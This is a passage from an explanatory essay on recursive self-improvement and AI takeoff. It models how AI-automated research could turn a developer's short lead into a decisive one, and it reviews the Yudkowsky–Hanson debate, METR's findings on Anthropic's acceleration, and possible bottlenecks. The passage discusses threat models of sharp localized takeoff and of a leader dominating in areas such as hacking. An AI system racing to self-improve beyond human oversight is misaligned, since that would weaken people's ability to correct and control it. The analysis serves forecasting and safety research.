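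Capability can't actually become infinite at month 24, so something must weaken the feedback before then, and the leader's gain depends on when that happens. If φ fell to 1 for each developer once its capability reached 6, which happens at month 20 for the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would settle at about 2.7. If progress stopped altogether at 6, the follower would catch up at month 24. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

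The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas real followers learn from papers, new staff and the leader's outputs. If the follower in the example had cut its lag to one month by month 23, the ratio would be 2 instead of 5. The model also has no limits on chips or data, and it uses the same c for both developers. A follower with fewer chips to run AI researchers would have a lower c and would fall behind even if it started level with the leader.

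### The takeoff debate

People who study the long-term future of AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff". In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether takeoff would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought a short lead would become decisive, because an AI that could improve its own design would use each gain to make the next one, inside a single project and faster than outsiders could copy. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly steady selection and a modest increase in brain size over our ape relatives produced an enormous jump in ability. Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a large stock of small innovations that no single team could produce alone, and that teams trade with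 and imitate one another. He thought the next great change in economic growth could be very fast, with the world economy doubling in weeks or months, but he expected many participants to share in it, as they had in farming and industry.

The lags of 2023 to 2026 favour Hanson's view so far, since several companies have reached each new level within months of each other. But they are weak evidence against a newer version of Yudkowsky's view. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a "sharp localized takeoff" from an undiscovered kind of AI. This AI would be built around a fairly simple core of intelligence and would use compute much more efficiently. The paper cites the human brain as proof that such an AI is possible. If its prediction is right, the gaps between today's language models are a poor guide to how far ahead the discoverer would be.

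Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a more gradual path in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued mainly that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, people will build one that is mediocre at it, which will already have sped things up. The leader's rivals would then have nearly as good systems, and the economy would already be adapting. A slow takeoff in this sense would still be faster than any growth in history, so Christiano's argument is against a sudden jump and doesn't imply decades of warning.

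Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group, asked whether AI could produce accelerating progress through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. In their 2025 work, the answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and their estimates range from well below 1 to well above it, with a central guess slightly above. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance for ten years.

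If AI does all the research and its output rises in proportion to its capability, r corresponds to φ = 2 − 1/r in the equation above, so an r of 1.2 gives a φ of only about 1.17. With the same c as before, a four-month lag would then take more than nine years to become a twofold difference, compared with 20 months when φ is 2. But automation would probably also raise c, the pace of progress at the moment of automation, which can matter as much as the feedback that follows. With c at 1/4 instead of 1/24, the difference would be about threefold by month 4 and 64-fold by month 20.

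*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how a short lead might become a large one. In it, an American company's rivals are three to nine months behind. By autumn 2027, the company's AI researchers have sped up algorithmic progress about 50-fold, and a Chinese rival is about two months behind. At that speed, two months of progress equals about eight years at the ordinary pace. The 50-fold speed-up is an assumption about what superhuman researchers could do, and nobody has measured anything close to it.

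*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes automated AI research as a potential "major strategic surprise" but records disagreement among experts about how likely it is.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that the important levels are AL3 and AL4. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

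Claude led less than 1% of the work in Anthropic's index in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and calls it a prototype, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

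OpenAI reported similar growth that month and said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to *2027*, a digest of company announcements by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by August. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the same OpenAI post that shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

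OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November, a rating it had not given any model it had previously released. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43% (about 1.8 times as fast), while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 15% (about 1.2 times as fast). The test used short experiments on a single H100 chip, so it doesn't show whether Astra could find improvements that hold at full scale.

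Measures of activity, such as the amount of code merged, are poor measures of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development, and the company reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

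AI working alone has been less impressive in independent tests. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, the task in a public competition where people had already achieved a cumulative 33-fold speed-up over 82 steps. The models started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 each, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the research literature, concludes that some systems can, in limited settings, improve how they make later improvements, but that no study has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

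### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk singles out models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In February 2026 the company published its argument about the risk from automated research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) judged in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI takes over research completely.

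Anthropic did not claim a doubling in its later estimates. It estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and at 1.7 times in a later document on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR investigated Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with access to staff, compute data and unreleased models' results, and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. Allowing for doubts about the index itself, METR judges that they have improved about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

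METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, although CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR considers that figure uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own; people still do the research, with AI as an assistant.

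Several things weaken this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he promised that Anthropic would produce its own analysis. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate real improvement, and the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

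Staff polls gave a far higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these informal answers as very weak evidence, and a whole company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do.

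Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold depends on which past pace of progress is used as the baseline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. Anthropic's policy uses the pace of 2018–2024, while METR compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates a faster trend to early 2024. If so, METR's baseline was already faster than Anthropic's, and doubling it would more than double Anthropic's.

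Sceptics looked mostly at public models. Todd concluded in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's internal score for Claude Mythos Preview to the public ECI scale and found a smaller jump than Anthropic had, though his converted score for at least one older model does not match the published one. In September, Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

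Naam's reading and METR's can both be right. thezvi points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The case for a lasting acceleration rests largely on the three newest models in METR's data, which Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when METR wrote its report. People who see only public scores would learn of such an acceleration months late.

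Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use a new training method. Such a method can speed up progress for a while without making the next discovery easier.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

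φ rises above 1 only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement at least as large in proportion, so a single speed-up, even a twofold one, is not enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what meeting this condition would take in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call it "self-sustaining acceleration", because progress would speed up even if a company added no people or chips.

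They measure feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The total elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to current algorithm quality plays the same role as φ. If it is below 1, progress fizzles out, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Economists have found values well below 1 for traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers.

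AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms make better models and better models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links along that path.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, relative to growth in research effort | 1 (each roughly triples) |
| ECI points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient | 6.5 |
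| Rise in research productivity needed for each extra ECI point | 15% |
| Rise in research productivity estimated for each extra ECI point | 9% |

The 15% is 1 ÷ 6.5. The 9% is based on reports by Anthropic staff of a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when coding agents were new and their benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. On this calculation, the feedback was real but below the 15% a point needed to sustain an acceleration.

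The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms become about ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of training, rather than three times as the calculation assumes. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

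The same arithmetic applies to the October staff poll. Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 22 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If staff really were 12 times as productive with a model at Fable 5.1's level, productivity would rise about 12% per point, or less if their internal model was stronger. That is higher than 9% and would clear the lower threshold, but not the 15% one.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how research responds to better models, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising, so the current figure could be higher.

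### Where the loop could stall

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model costs 2 units, split evenly between two parts. If AI makes one part ten times cheaper, the total falls to 1.1 units, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if AI makes that part free, the gain is only twofold, and further progress depends on the other part.

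Anthropic found that human review became the slowest step once Claude wrote most of its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This bottleneck may not last long, because the company can relieve it if it comes to trust AI reviewers.

Research gains may also get harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the fruit within its reach, then contributes nothing more until a better robot arrives. Such an agent could look impressive for a few weeks without changing the long-run pace of research.

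Computing power is another possible limit. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, so nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have mostly helped at large scale. In their extreme example, better algorithms raise capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A leader with excellent AI researchers but no new chips would then stall, though one that already owned more chips than its rivals would keep its advantage.

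Economic feedback helps the leader more slowly. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for building better models. This loop needs new hardware and new customers, and it benefits whichever company earns the most.

AI could also become much better at AI research without improving equally at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in all areas, because the industry has concentrated on coding and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, where a program can check the answer, from broad ones. A leader that accelerated only in narrow abilities might dominate in software and mathematics, and probably in hacking, but remain ordinary at running factories or persuading governments.

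METR found no convincing evidence that any bottleneck would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the likely obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot weigh the evidence.

### What a faster leader would do to the gap

Suppose that a leader moves at 1.9 times the old pace while a follower three months behind stays at the old pace and copies nothing. After a year, the follower would have reached the level the leader had just over seven months earlier, but it would need almost 14 more months at the old pace to reach the leader's current level. If both developers sped up equally, the lag would shorten if they did so at the same time and stay about the same if the follower did so three months later.

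No such gap opened in public between October 2025 and December 2026. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about three months of one another. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but its rivals are probably speeding up too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was already shortening the company's training and release times, according to therandomarchivist. METR has not published a comparable investigation of any other company, so outsiders don't know whether Anthropic is accelerating faster than its rivals.

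Followers also benefit somewhat from the leader's research. They can use the leader's released models as research assistants, subject to its terms and restrictions, and their own models are only months behind. A leader that kept its best model for itself would cut off this help and lose sales, but that could be worthwhile if each month of private use made the next month's research much faster.

Forecasters brought their dates forward in the autumn. therandomarchivist reports that on 10 November all six researchers at the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of their extrapolations gives a 65% chance by the end of the year. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's report, so it adds little independent evidence. In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic moved his preferred year for full self-improvement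 from 2028 to 2027, partly because of a test of research judgement called TasteVal. The best result on one measure had recently doubled every three months, but it doubled every 14.6 months on a stricter measure that compares the quality of results for a fixed budget.

Lags in months would be a poor early warning of a leader pulling away, since the lag stays at four months throughout the φ = 2 example. The score gap is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues treat each ECI point as the same percentage increase in capability, so a growing ratio between leader and follower would appear as a widening gap in points. The gap between closed and open-weight models averaged about 8 points in early 2026. It should start to climb if feedback inside the leading labs became self-sustaining and followers could not copy the results, provided that the labs released the resulting models.
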